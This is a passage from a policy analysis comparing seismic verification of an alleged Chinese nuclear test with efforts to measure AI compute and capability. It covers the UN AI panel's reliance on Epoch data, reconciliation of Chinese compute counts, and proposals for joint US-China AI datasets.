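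NORSAR, an independent Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, was just as cautious. It found the same signal and noticed that the compressional waves, which push and pull the rock, were strong compared with the shear waves, which shake it sideways. Explosions often produce that pattern, but so do some earthquakes, and NORSAR had data from only one good station, so it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

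Decoupling makes the yield very hard to work out. A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT with the constants for Semipalatinsk and about 16 tonnes with those for Nevada. Liang cites the American National Academies' finding that a cavity in rock can reduce the apparent yield 20 to 40 times. The true yield could then be about 100 to 600 tonnes, which fits the American account. A mining blast of a few tonnes or a small natural tremor would also fit the signal. The calculation is also rough because seismologists fitted the constants to tests thousands of times larger.

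Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, looked for events that the CTBTO's routine analysis might have missed. He compared recordings from its network with the waveforms of 76 earlier events in the region, which can detect signals about ten times weaker than usual. He knew only the date of the alleged test, from news reports, so he searched three days of recordings and found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during working hours and in places with a history of such activity, which suggested that mines and other industry had caused them. He identified none as a nuclear test.

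The Washington think tank CSIS thought the strongest seismic event that day was unlikely to be connected to the alleged test. The CTBTO's bulletin lists the event at 10:38 GMT with a magnitude of 3.9. The US Geological Survey recorded it at the same minute with a magnitude of 4.1, about 200 km from the test site. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that satellite images neither supported nor disproved the American charge.

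China and the United States could reach opposite conclusions from the same network because each used the findings that supported its case. Neither accused the CTBTO of falsifying anything. China's use of the first statement is weak evidence that it trusts the network, since the statement favored China. Stronger evidence of trust would be Beijing accepting a finding against itself, or Washington withdrawing its accusation for lack of proof, as it eventually did with the Soviet Union.

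An inspection could settle more than further analysis, but the treaty does not yet allow one. In September 2026, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were instead holding quiet talks about China's arsenal and the suspected tests. Five days later, the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

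In October CNN reported that the United States and China had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, and that China had raised the idea first (CNA, *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites*, 2026). The Chinese news site Guancha said they had also discussed test sites, but stressed that the contacts were informal and that Reuters could not confirm them. Visits would be a small step compared with 1986, when American seismologists left instruments running near a Soviet test site. By July, China had held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground tests, on spying charges for more than 18 months (Valerio and McCarthy, *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months*, 2026).

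## The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

Since February 2026, the United Nations has had a panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews measurements made by others. The UN has no network of instruments for AI like the one the CTBTO runs, which allows it to give Washington and Beijing the same recordings.

The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, together with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss its findings. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the idea to an earlier UN advisory body, which concluded that international talks on AI lacked a basis of scientific fact. The panel must publish a yearly report that draws together existing research, and it is not allowed to tell governments what to do.

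### Forty members, two votes against

The members came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies, according to Secretary-General António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. They serve in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government. The list in the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) includes two Chinese members, two Americans, one Russian and one Iranian. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

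The list gives members' countries rather than their employers, so it understates the American presence. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, has taught at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Silvio Savarese, listed under Italy, has taught at Stanford. Other members are close to their own governments. Wang Jian, who built Alibaba's cloud business, now runs a government-backed research institute in China, according to Semafor's *Token diplomacy*. Ukraine objected to the Russian member's ties to state institutions, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*.

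The rule that panel members serve in a personal capacity protects those who disagree with their governments. It also means no government has committed itself to anything the panel writes. By contrast, the governments on the IAEA's Board vote in their own names.

The General Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Desmarais reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that the United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The United States had asked for a recorded vote, according to the UN's account of the meeting.

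Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to stop trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so her complaint applies more to the UN's wider ambitions than to the panel's own work. Washington had already opposed the UN's plans at a Security Council debate the previous September, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The panel had not yet published any figures, so Lovelace was disputing its legitimacy rather than its accuracy.

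The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, welcomed the appointments. In the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay's delegation repeated the bloc's view that selection should be open, inclusive and based on merit.

The panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American foundation, as its donors. All three governments are American allies, but neither the US nor the Chinese government is a listed donor. The UN's office for digital technologies coordinates the secretariat.

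The General Assembly also limited the panel to "the non-military domain", so its report leaves out autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI. The limit probably made the panel easier for governments to accept, but it excludes the uses that rivals have most reason to hide. It is hard to apply to compute, because a cluster that trains a chatbot could also train a targeting system.

### Where the panel's figures came from

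The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. In between, it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It had little time to collect data, and data collection was not part of its mandate. Most of the report's main figures on compute and capability come from a few American groups.

The most quoted figures give the United States 75% of computing power and China 15%. The panel took them from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Konstantin Pilz was at Georgetown University in Washington, and his three co-authors were at Epoch AI, which now maintains the dataset.

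The panel's chart of benchmark scores also uses Epoch's data. One of its three lines shows the best score on FrontierMath, which rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel does not mention that OpenAI paid for the benchmark. OpenAI had announced a score of just over 25% in December 2024, so the 19% presumably follows a narrower rule about which results count.

The panel adapted an Epoch chart of METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In its summary, the panel says this length doubles every four to seven months. That range is wide for anyone planning ahead. If agents can now handle four-hour tasks, in two years they could handle tasks of about 43 hours at the slower rate and 256 hours at the faster one.

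| Figure in the panel's report | Source the panel credits | Upstream source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power by country | Pilz and colleagues | The same dataset, now part of Epoch AI's data |
| Benchmark scores over time | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks that agents complete | Epoch AI's chart | METR |
| Notable models by country | Stanford HAI | Epoch AI |
| Cloud companies' spending and AI companies' revenue | Epoch AI | Company figures that Epoch AI compiled |

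Anyone who doubts Epoch therefore has reason to doubt much of what the UN panel has published on the AI race. The panel openly credits Epoch under its charts, but a reader has to follow the notes to learn that the compute split ultimately comes from Epoch too.

### What Pilz and colleagues counted

To build the dataset, Pilz and colleagues ran automated Google searches that returned more than 20,000 web pages. They used an OpenAI model to pick out mentions of AI supercomputers and their chips, then checked the roughly 2,500 candidates by hand. They also used existing lists of supercomputers and models. A system qualified if, when it began operating, it had at least 1% of the computing speed of the world's leading AI supercomputer.

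The full dataset had 825 entries. Pilz and colleagues removed 99 that fell outside the definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be single sites, 15 they were unsure existed and 113 that were still only planned. They used the remaining 470 systems to work out each country's share as of March 2025. The panel describes the result as covering the 500 largest known clusters in 2025. This is close enough for most purposes, but the researchers did not select the systems by ranking clusters and taking the top 500.

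They estimate that their data covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage varies greatly between companies. They found about 43% of the chips that Meta was reported to own, 3% of those at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and none of those at Apple or Tencent. They found few of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China and less than 4% of Google's own chips.

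National shares can still be right if the gaps are similar everywhere, and Pilz and colleagues think the gaps are similar enough. They compared their Chinese total with an estimate from the market research firm IDC and found that it captured 10–20% of IDC's estimate in every year from 2020 to 2024. They found no reliable total for any other country, so they could not check the American figure the same way.

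The 10–20% range for the dataset's coverage leaves room for large errors in the national shares. Suppose the dataset covered 20% of American capacity, 10% of Chinese capacity and 15% of everyone else's. The true shares would then be about 63% for the United States and 25% for China. If the American and Chinese rates were reversed, the shares would be about 84% and 8%. The American lead over China would be 2.5 to 1 in the first case and 10 to 1 in the second. Epoch's separate estimate from chip sales and customs records, which gives the United States 72% and China about 10% of the compute added since 2022, suggests that the true shares lie between these extremes.

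The dataset's trends are less reliable than its shares. Its Chinese total grew by a factor of 3.5 in 2024, while IDC's grew by a factor of 1.7. The difference arose because Pilz and colleagues found 20% of Chinese capacity that year, up from 10% the year before, which doubled the apparent growth factor. They also recorded a Chinese share of about 40% at the start of 2022 but were unsure whether it was real.

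The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. The 75% and 15% figures compare the chips' speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a ratio of five to one. In H100-equivalents, the same dataset has 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China, or nearly eight to one. This unit also takes into account the speed gained from 8-bit arithmetic. The H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, but many of the Chinese systems in the dataset seem to gain little. Neither ratio is wrong, but two governments negotiating a limit on compute would each prefer the unit that made its own stock look smaller.

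Outsiders cannot check how Pilz and colleagues found the Chinese systems, because the researchers cut that part of the method from the paper, along with details that would identify the systems. They invited readers to ask for the method by email. They had a good reason to protect their sources, since Chinese web pages cited in earlier reports had later lost information or carried malware. An Epoch employee also checked most of the Chinese entries a second time. Still, a reader in Beijing cannot follow this work line by line, as they can SIPRI's estimate of China's military budget. The Chinese government could compare the total with its own records, but it would have to publish them to prove an error.

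Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose their supercomputers, because announcements of new systems in the late 2010s and early 2020s often led to American sanctions. In 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the main public ranking of supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues found that this secrecy had not reduced their coverage, but it could if Chinese companies conclude that every announcement ends up in an American database.

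### How the compute share changed in the retelling

Pilz and colleagues wrote that the United States had about 75% of the performance "in our dataset", though one of their headings omits that qualification. The UN panel's main text keeps part of the qualification by referring to the largest "known" clusters. The panel's summary omits "known" and refers to the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. A caption elsewhere in the report gives the American share as "close to 75% of global artificial intelligence compute capacity", which is a much bigger claim because the dataset leaves out most of the world's AI chips.

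In *AI explained*, an article for the UN's news service, Dickinson wrote that the United States "possesses" around three-quarters of the computing power. Pilz and colleagues had counted the machines by location and warned that their owners and users might be in other countries.

The panel stretched at least one other figure. It wrote that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, but the blog post it cited, by Google's chief executive, was about Google.

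CGAIG's review of the report did not dispute the American share of compute. It also reprinted the panel's charts of benchmark scores and company spending, but gave their source as "Original report" and dropped the credit to Epoch, whose data was behind both. CGAIG was citing the document it had read, as most readers will. It was not trying to hide a source it distrusted, since it credits Epoch openly in its own index of AI governance.

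Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, said at the launch that the unequal benefits of AI were "now on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside", according to a UN press release (2026). This was an exaggeration, at least for the compute share, because the panel cited one paper for that figure and mentioned no separate check.

### Geneva and the official responses

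The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. China's ambassador there, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for work on AI. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products without pressure and without taking sides. Nothing in the account by Xinhua's Russian-language service suggests he questioned the panel's data.

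Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) described the report neutrally as an assessment by 40 independent experts. Xinhua's Chinese-language story went slightly further, calling the report an important reference for the discussions. The Chinese story also covered a presentation on AI management and governance by Song Haitao, the panel's other Chinese member. Song said that developing countries could not test or audit AI for themselves because infrastructure and leading models were unevenly distributed. He praised China for helping these countries through the UN.

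Song's praise may have been sincere, but it shows why Washington might have little confidence in the personal-capacity rule. Wang Jian also spoke in Geneva, at a meeting of a Chinese-led group of countries where officials and executives promoted open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere. Semafor reported that Trump administration officials were notably absent from the AI for Good summit in Geneva that week, although Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented.

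CGAIG saw the donor list as typical of organisations that are supposed to serve poorer countries but depend on rich ones and a few foundations. It wanted funding to come with shared ownership and warned against support that brought only "the input of agendas". It also wanted developing countries to help build assessments instead of only being their subject. It did not suggest that a donor had influenced any figure.

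The evidence on Russia and India is more about the panel's membership than its numbers. Russia voted for a list that included a Russian, Andrei Neznamov. Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist, is also a member. A government can support a list of experts without accepting a particular estimate of its rivals' compute.

The United States therefore opposed a panel that relies heavily on American data, and China supported it. Both positions make sense if the governments cared more about who would run the discussion than about who produced the data. The compute share is also useful to both, since Washington can cite it as proof of American leadership and Beijing can use it to argue that AI is too concentrated in one country and that others need China's open models. China's silence about the figure is therefore only weak evidence that it trusts the source. The panel's Chinese members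 would face a harder test if the panel endorsed CAISI's estimate that China lags by eight months, or Epoch's estimate that smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute.

Opinion outside government was mixed. Several participants in a discussion later in July at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, valued the report's diagnosis because it covered safety and security as well as help for poorer countries. Others found the Geneva talks too abstract, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Its reading list includes an article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues whose title states that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence.

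### The International AI Safety Report

Britain started an international review of AI science before the UN panel existed. The review followed the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), still has a document number from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry that AISI belongs to. The report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel also covers health, education, jobs and culture.

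Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. A team of researchers writes it, and an advisory panel comments on the drafts. About 30 countries and international organisations nominate the advisers, so governments are more directly involved in choosing them than in choosing the UN panel's members, whom the General Assembly approved as a single list. But Britain provides the secretariat, so a Chinese official could reasonably regard the report as a British project despite its foreign advisers.

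Chinese scientists nonetheless contribute to the Safety Report, including Zeng Yi, who leads the AGILE Index, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, two prominent computer scientists from Tsinghua University. The United States supported the first full edition in 2025 but reportedly declined to back the February 2026 edition. If so, Washington withheld support from both international reviews in the same month, even though many of the Safety Report's writers work at American universities and research groups.

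China may have made more use of the Safety Report than of the UN panel's figures. The report sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from the wide use of AI across society. Participants at the Brookings discussion said that these categories now appear in Chinese AI law and influence how China tracks such risks. They also said that California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw on the report. If they are right about China, this use goes further than quoting the report in a newspaper, because officials have to work with the categories. Still, a government can adopt a rival's risk categories more easily than it can accept a rival's estimate of its weaknesses.

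Both reviews warn about job losses, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and find that the methods for measuring risk are poor. Some Brookings participants thought the reports had helped bring international forums closer together on AI risk.

The agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share people and sources. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Ravindran, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany contributed to both. Nestor Maslej, who edited Stanford's AI Index for years, also contributed to the Safety Report. The UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its central points, including the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before they have good evidence or wait until it may be too late.

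In the earlier example, one report from a neutral source raised a sceptical official's belief from 50% to 82%. A second report from an equally good source that had done its own research would raise it to 95%. But if the second source only repeats the first, the official learns nothing new and should stay at 82%. An official who mistakes this repetition for independent confirmation will be far too confident.

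Different experts reviewed the evidence for the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, and each group could have rejected weak studies. The second review therefore adds some assurance about how to interpret the data, but very little about whether the data are correct. For example, forty experts reading Pilz and colleagues' paper can notice that it covers 10–20% of capacity, but they cannot find the missing clusters from the paper.

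### What an international review adds

International members can change which questions a review covers. The UN panel writes at length about languages, which some of its members have researched themselves. Anna Korhonen of Finland co-wrote a study the panel cites on how AI serves the world's languages, and Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates led one on African languages. The panel gives the example of Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into Tigrinya has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An Ethiopian official might find this more useful than another chart of American and Chinese models.

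The Chinese and Russian members may also have influenced the report's emphasis, which would not have required the panel to change any numbers. The panel describes open-source AI as a critical pillar of modern technology and credits the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek with strongly boosting its growth, though it also warns that nobody can recall such models once they are public. The report lists AI Journey, a conference organised by the Russian state-controlled bank Sber, alongside the international AI summits as a place where developers and governments meet. An American group would have been less likely to think of including it.

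A UN document is also easier to quote. Chinese technical staff do not seem to need the UN's name, since CAICT's researchers already take data directly from Epoch. A diplomat might need it, because citing a San Francisco nonprofit invites questions about its funders that citing a UN panel with Chinese members does not. SIPRI, which is based in Sweden, does something similar when it publishes warhead estimates by American researchers. In both cases the figure gains legitimacy without becoming more accurate, and readers may think that more people have checked it than actually have.

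The members' consent is also some evidence that they accept the data. Wang and Song put their names to a report that describes a large American lead in compute, and the two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, put theirs to one that praises Chinese models. But the panel asks only for "broad" agreement and does not expect each member to endorse every point, so the report doesn't show whether any member questioned the 75% figure.

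Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argued that the UN's dialogue cannot bind the United States or China and will do the most good by helping other countries follow common technical standards. Costa Rica proposed in Geneva that countries reach a minimum level of compatibility by 2027. Chatham House thinks this could begin with shared terms, comparable risk categories and tests in many languages.

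Shared definitions would help with the figures too. Pilz and colleagues had to decide whether two buildings on one campus were one supercomputer or two, and which type of arithmetic to use when comparing performance. Epoch's staff decide which models are notable. A UN panel with members from rival countries could settle such definitions without collecting any data. A government that had agreed to them would find it harder to complain later that the Americans had chosen them.

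The panel's members serve until February 2029, and it plans a full report in 2027 and shorter papers on particular subjects. The dialogue's future is less certain, because it has no mandate to meet again after its next meeting, in New York in May 2027. Even with agreed definitions, the panel would depend on Epoch for the count of clusters unless companies or governments gave it their own lists, which it has no power to demand.

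## Proposals for AI data produced jointly by rivals

China's government publishes its own count of the country's AI compute. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025), citing the industry ministry, gives the total as 788 exaflops, or 788 quintillion calculations per second, at the end of June 2025. An H100 chip performs 0.99 quadrillion 16-bit calculations per second, so the official total equals about 0.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on China, estimates 2.8 million in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

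Most of the gap between the two counts disappears when they cover the same date and the same chips. Without that adjustment, one figure is 3.5 times the other, and two governments could hardly negotiate a limit on compute with a gap that large.

### Why the two counts differ

The difference in dates explains about 40% of the gap. ChinaTalk added up the chips China had acquired by roughly the end of 2025, and the official total had doubled by then. The later official figures come from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026), Internet Info Agency (2026), and 周 and 赵's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026).

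| Date | Body that gave the figure | Exaflops | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Industry ministry | 788 | 0.80 |
| December 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 1.61 |
| June 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,185 | 2.21 |
| June 2026 | National Institute of Data Development | 2,400 | 2.42 |
| September 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,592 | 2.62 |

Rented chips explain another half. ChinaTalk includes about 1.03 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies use in foreign data centres, whereas the official total appears to cover only facilities in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that such rentals are legal under American law. In one deal, China's Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips at a Japanese cloud provider. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so this deal accounts for only about 4% of ChinaTalk's estimate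 for rented chips. ChinaTalk had to guess the number of unreported deals, and its range for rented compute runs from 0.6 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's estimate falls to 1.8 million: 0.90 million made by Chinese companies, 0.46 million imported legally and 0.45 million smuggled. That is about 0.2 million more than the official total of 1.6 million for December 2025, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the smuggling estimate alone.

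China gives its totals in FP16, a 16-bit format, while ChinaTalk compares chips by their 8-bit speed. This difference doesn't change the H100-equivalent value of most Nvidia chips in China, because they run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, as the H100 does. The older A100, for example, counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents in either format. Only chips that gain less from 8-bit arithmetic would change in value. The greater risk is that an analyst might mix the formats. Dividing China's 16-bit total by the H100's 8-bit speed would give 0.4 million H100-equivalents for June 2025 instead of 0.8 million.

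The 788 exaflops figure is probably in FP16. The National Bureau of Statistics (2026) carried a report that gives the June 2026 total in FP16 and the year's growth as 177%, which matches the increase from 788 to 2,185 exaflops.

Undeclared chips are the hardest part to reconcile. The official total was about 0.25 million higher than ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.36 million for legal imports and Chinese-made chips. Chinese makers may have sold more than ChinaTalk thinks, or the official total may include some smuggled chips. The second explanation is plausible because, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out, selling smuggled chips is legal inside China. A data centre may therefore have little reason to hide them from a Chinese ministry.

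Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get about 530,000. It then estimated sales by vendors inside China, which gave about 700,000. Its combined estimate of 660,000 would raise ChinaTalk's total inside China to 2.0 million. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that authorities and journalists detect, which Epoch AI assumed was about a quarter, though it thought anything from 10% to 80% was plausible.

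Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, published by ChinaTalk, also reaches 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but starts from how much work China's AI systems do. Corvino estimated that running finished models, including to answer users, would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. He assumed that the chips doing this work are busy 55% of the time, which requires about 431,000 of them, and added 128,000 for training. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, and divided the total by 0.2 to get 2.8 million. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million and assuming 30% would give 1.9 million, so the match with the first estimate is weak confirmation.

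The industry ministry's own utilisation rate for June 2026 was 71.4%, but it covers racks in all kinds of data centres and probably measures how many of them hold equipment. Using it in Corvino's last step would be a mistake, and would give a total of only 0.8 million. Two delegations could easily make that mistake if they had agreed to report "utilisation" without defining the word.

China's two official totals for June 2026 also differ from each other by 10%, or about 0.2 million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the unexplained gap with ChinaTalk. The official figures measure progress towards the industry ministry's target of 9,800 exaflops by 2030, nearly four times the latest total, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). That target gives officials a reason to count generously, whereas an international limit would give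 them a reason to count strictly.

### What each side would have to disclose

Beijing could answer many of these questions by publishing its method. Foreign readers need to know which chips qualify, whether a chip counts when it is bought or when it is first used, and whether the total includes restricted American chips. The necessary records probably exist. A national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities, according to CCPIT, and the industry ministry counted 52 sites with more than 10,000 accelerator cards each in June 2026, up from 42 at the end of 2025.

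Beijing would still be unlikely to list smuggled chips by model, because the list would help American investigators find the sellers. It could instead declare a single total for all chips. That would let it avoid admitting that some were smuggled, but the total would be harder to check, because outsiders test such figures against the sales of each model.

American companies hold some of the best evidence on rented chips. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would say. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. ChinaTalk wants Washington to adopt such a rule and to make Nvidia disclose who uses its chips in South-East Asian data centres. Without such powers, the American government cannot share the data. Beijing could ask Chinese companies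 what they rent, but Washington would want to compare their answers with the records of the companies that rent out the chips.

The United States would also have to declare its own chips, and a few companies could supply most of the data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents. It puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, but this excludes smuggled chips, rented chips and those from Chinese makers other than Huawei. An American negotiator therefore couldn't fairly compare the 5% with a full American total.

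### What rivals could safely share

Sharing data can also help a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assessed the risks of cooperating on methods for verifying claims about AI, shared protocols, shared infrastructure, and model evaluations. They asked whether each could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They judged cooperation to be easier on verification research and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but did not advise against trying the harder areas.

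Their worry about evaluations depends on how closely the two sides work together. Writing benchmark questions together carries little risk, but testing models together may require each side to give the other access to its testing systems or even its models, and a hostile partner could tamper with either.

Evaluators also know techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which a rival could use to improve its own models. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for.

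Bucknall and colleagues suggest choosing less sensitive subjects, such as how often a model produces false or biased content. Early experiments also suggest that a secure testing environment can keep the questions private. These two governments would still find it hard to agree on a subject. Beijing would not accept the list of Communist Party narratives that CAISI used to test DeepSeek's models. Mathematics or translation would be safer subjects to start with, although neither government is very concerned about how well a rival's models translate.

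Verification reveals less because it only tests an existing claim. An inspector who checks whether a site holds the 20,000 chips its owner declared does not need to learn what the chips are doing. The inspector might still see how the site is protected, and a partner who helped design the checking equipment might hide a flaw that allows cheating. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

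They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each government knew in advance how much the others could see. A compute agreement could similarly fix how precise declarations should be, for example to the nearest 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so their ranking does not show which joint data would be most useful. They all work at Western institutions, and a Chinese team might rank the risks differently. A government with fewer chips may think it more dangerous to reveal how many it has than to share its tests.

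### Tests so far

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the European Union formed in November 2024, has come closest to a joint evaluation. China is not a member. American, British and Singaporean staff led a pilot test of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1, which covered its general knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a given text. The members used two software tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot. NIST warned afterwards that small differences in method could affect the results. A later exercise covered ten languages, including Mandarin, again without a Chinese institute.

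The pilot was a fairly easy case because the members were on good terms and anyone could download the model. CAISI and CAICT would face the same technical differences while each suspected the other of causing them on purpose.

By December 2025, CAICT's Fangsheng benchmark covered GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 and Claude 4.5 as well as the leading Chinese models. CAICT found that the best Chinese language models matched foreign ones in basic abilities but were clearly behind in reasoning. That finding goes against the interests of CAICT, a Chinese state institute, and agrees with what CAISI found for DeepSeek V4. The two testers may therefore disagree more about who should publish the results than about the results themselves.

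CAICT's complaints about benchmarks would also be familiar to American evaluators: test questions leak into training data, some developers cheat on rankings, and models used as automatic graders are biased. It expects countries to recognise one another's technical interfaces and test methods fairly easily, but expects their rules on privacy and ethics to stay different for a long time.

Safety tests would be harder to combine. CAICT and more than 30 companies, universities and research institutes have built a safety benchmark with over a million test items and more than 80 templates for attacking a model. Its main categories are "red lines", social ethics and data security, and Chinese and American testers would probably disagree about what belongs in the first two. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a programme in which Chinese companies register their models,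 CAICT tests them in June and July, and the companies then receive certificates. Given this relationship, an American company might doubt that CAICT would treat it equally, much as Chinese companies doubt CAISI.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is another possible partner. It was set up in early 2025 as China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, and its members include CAICT and Tsinghua University. It could talk to foreign institutes without committing the Chinese government, which would make a first meeting easier but would also weaken any agreement. CAICT would probably have to do much of the testing.

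### The talks of 2026

The United States and China now have official channels on AI, but they have not announced any data sharing. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue, and the United States also announced a channel for AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement included this.

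The incident channel could still lead to a small joint dataset. To use it, the two governments have to decide what counts as an incident, how serious one must be to report, and what details to share. Bucknall and colleagues list such definitions among the protocols that rivals could draw up with little risk. Counting the incidents each side reported every year would then take almost no extra work. The count would be a poor measure of safety, because a government that reported honestly would look worse than one that hid its accidents.

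### Four ways to build a joint dataset

Rival governments would need more than an emergency channel to produce a joint dataset on AI compute or capability. The four designs below differ mainly in who collects the data and who can see it.

| Design | Who collects the data | What the rival sees |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged declarations | Each government | The other's totals, and perhaps a list of sites |
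| One protocol, run separately | A laboratory on each side | The other's scores and test records |
| A dataset in a third country | The host's staff | Published totals |
| A UN registry | Every government that takes part | Whatever all members see |

In an exchange of declarations, each government would state its total compute on a fixed date and list its largest sites, much as Washington and Moscow listed their missile launchers in 1979. The threshold for listing a site would be fairer in H100-equivalents than in number of cards, which China already uses in its category of sites with more than 10,000 cards. Card counts are a bad measure because cards differ widely in performance. Ten thousand Siyuan 590s equal 2,600 H100-equivalents, while ten thousand B200s equal about 25,000.

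A government could lie, but large lies would be risky. Suppose each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. A site that declared 10,000 chips should then use about 14 megawatts, so a 100-megawatt power line would raise suspicion. Small sites would escape this check, and a company could split a cluster into several buildings to stay under the threshold. The declarations would therefore be a better guide to the largest training runs than to a country's total compute.

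Rented chips need their own counting rule, because chips that an American company owns in Malaysia and rents to a Chinese customer could appear in three countries' totals or in none. The simplest solution is to record each chip's location, owner and main user separately. Governments could then count chips by whichever of these an agreement called for, although identifying the main users would require cloud companies to reveal their customers.

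CAISI and CAICT could agree on the questions, settings and scoring, test the same open-weight models in their own laboratories, and publish the full records. Neither would need access to the other's systems. They would have to agree beforehand how large a difference between their scores was acceptable. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 500 tasks, two honest laboratories would get scores within about six percentage points of each other 95% of the time. With 2,000 tasks, the margin would be about three points.

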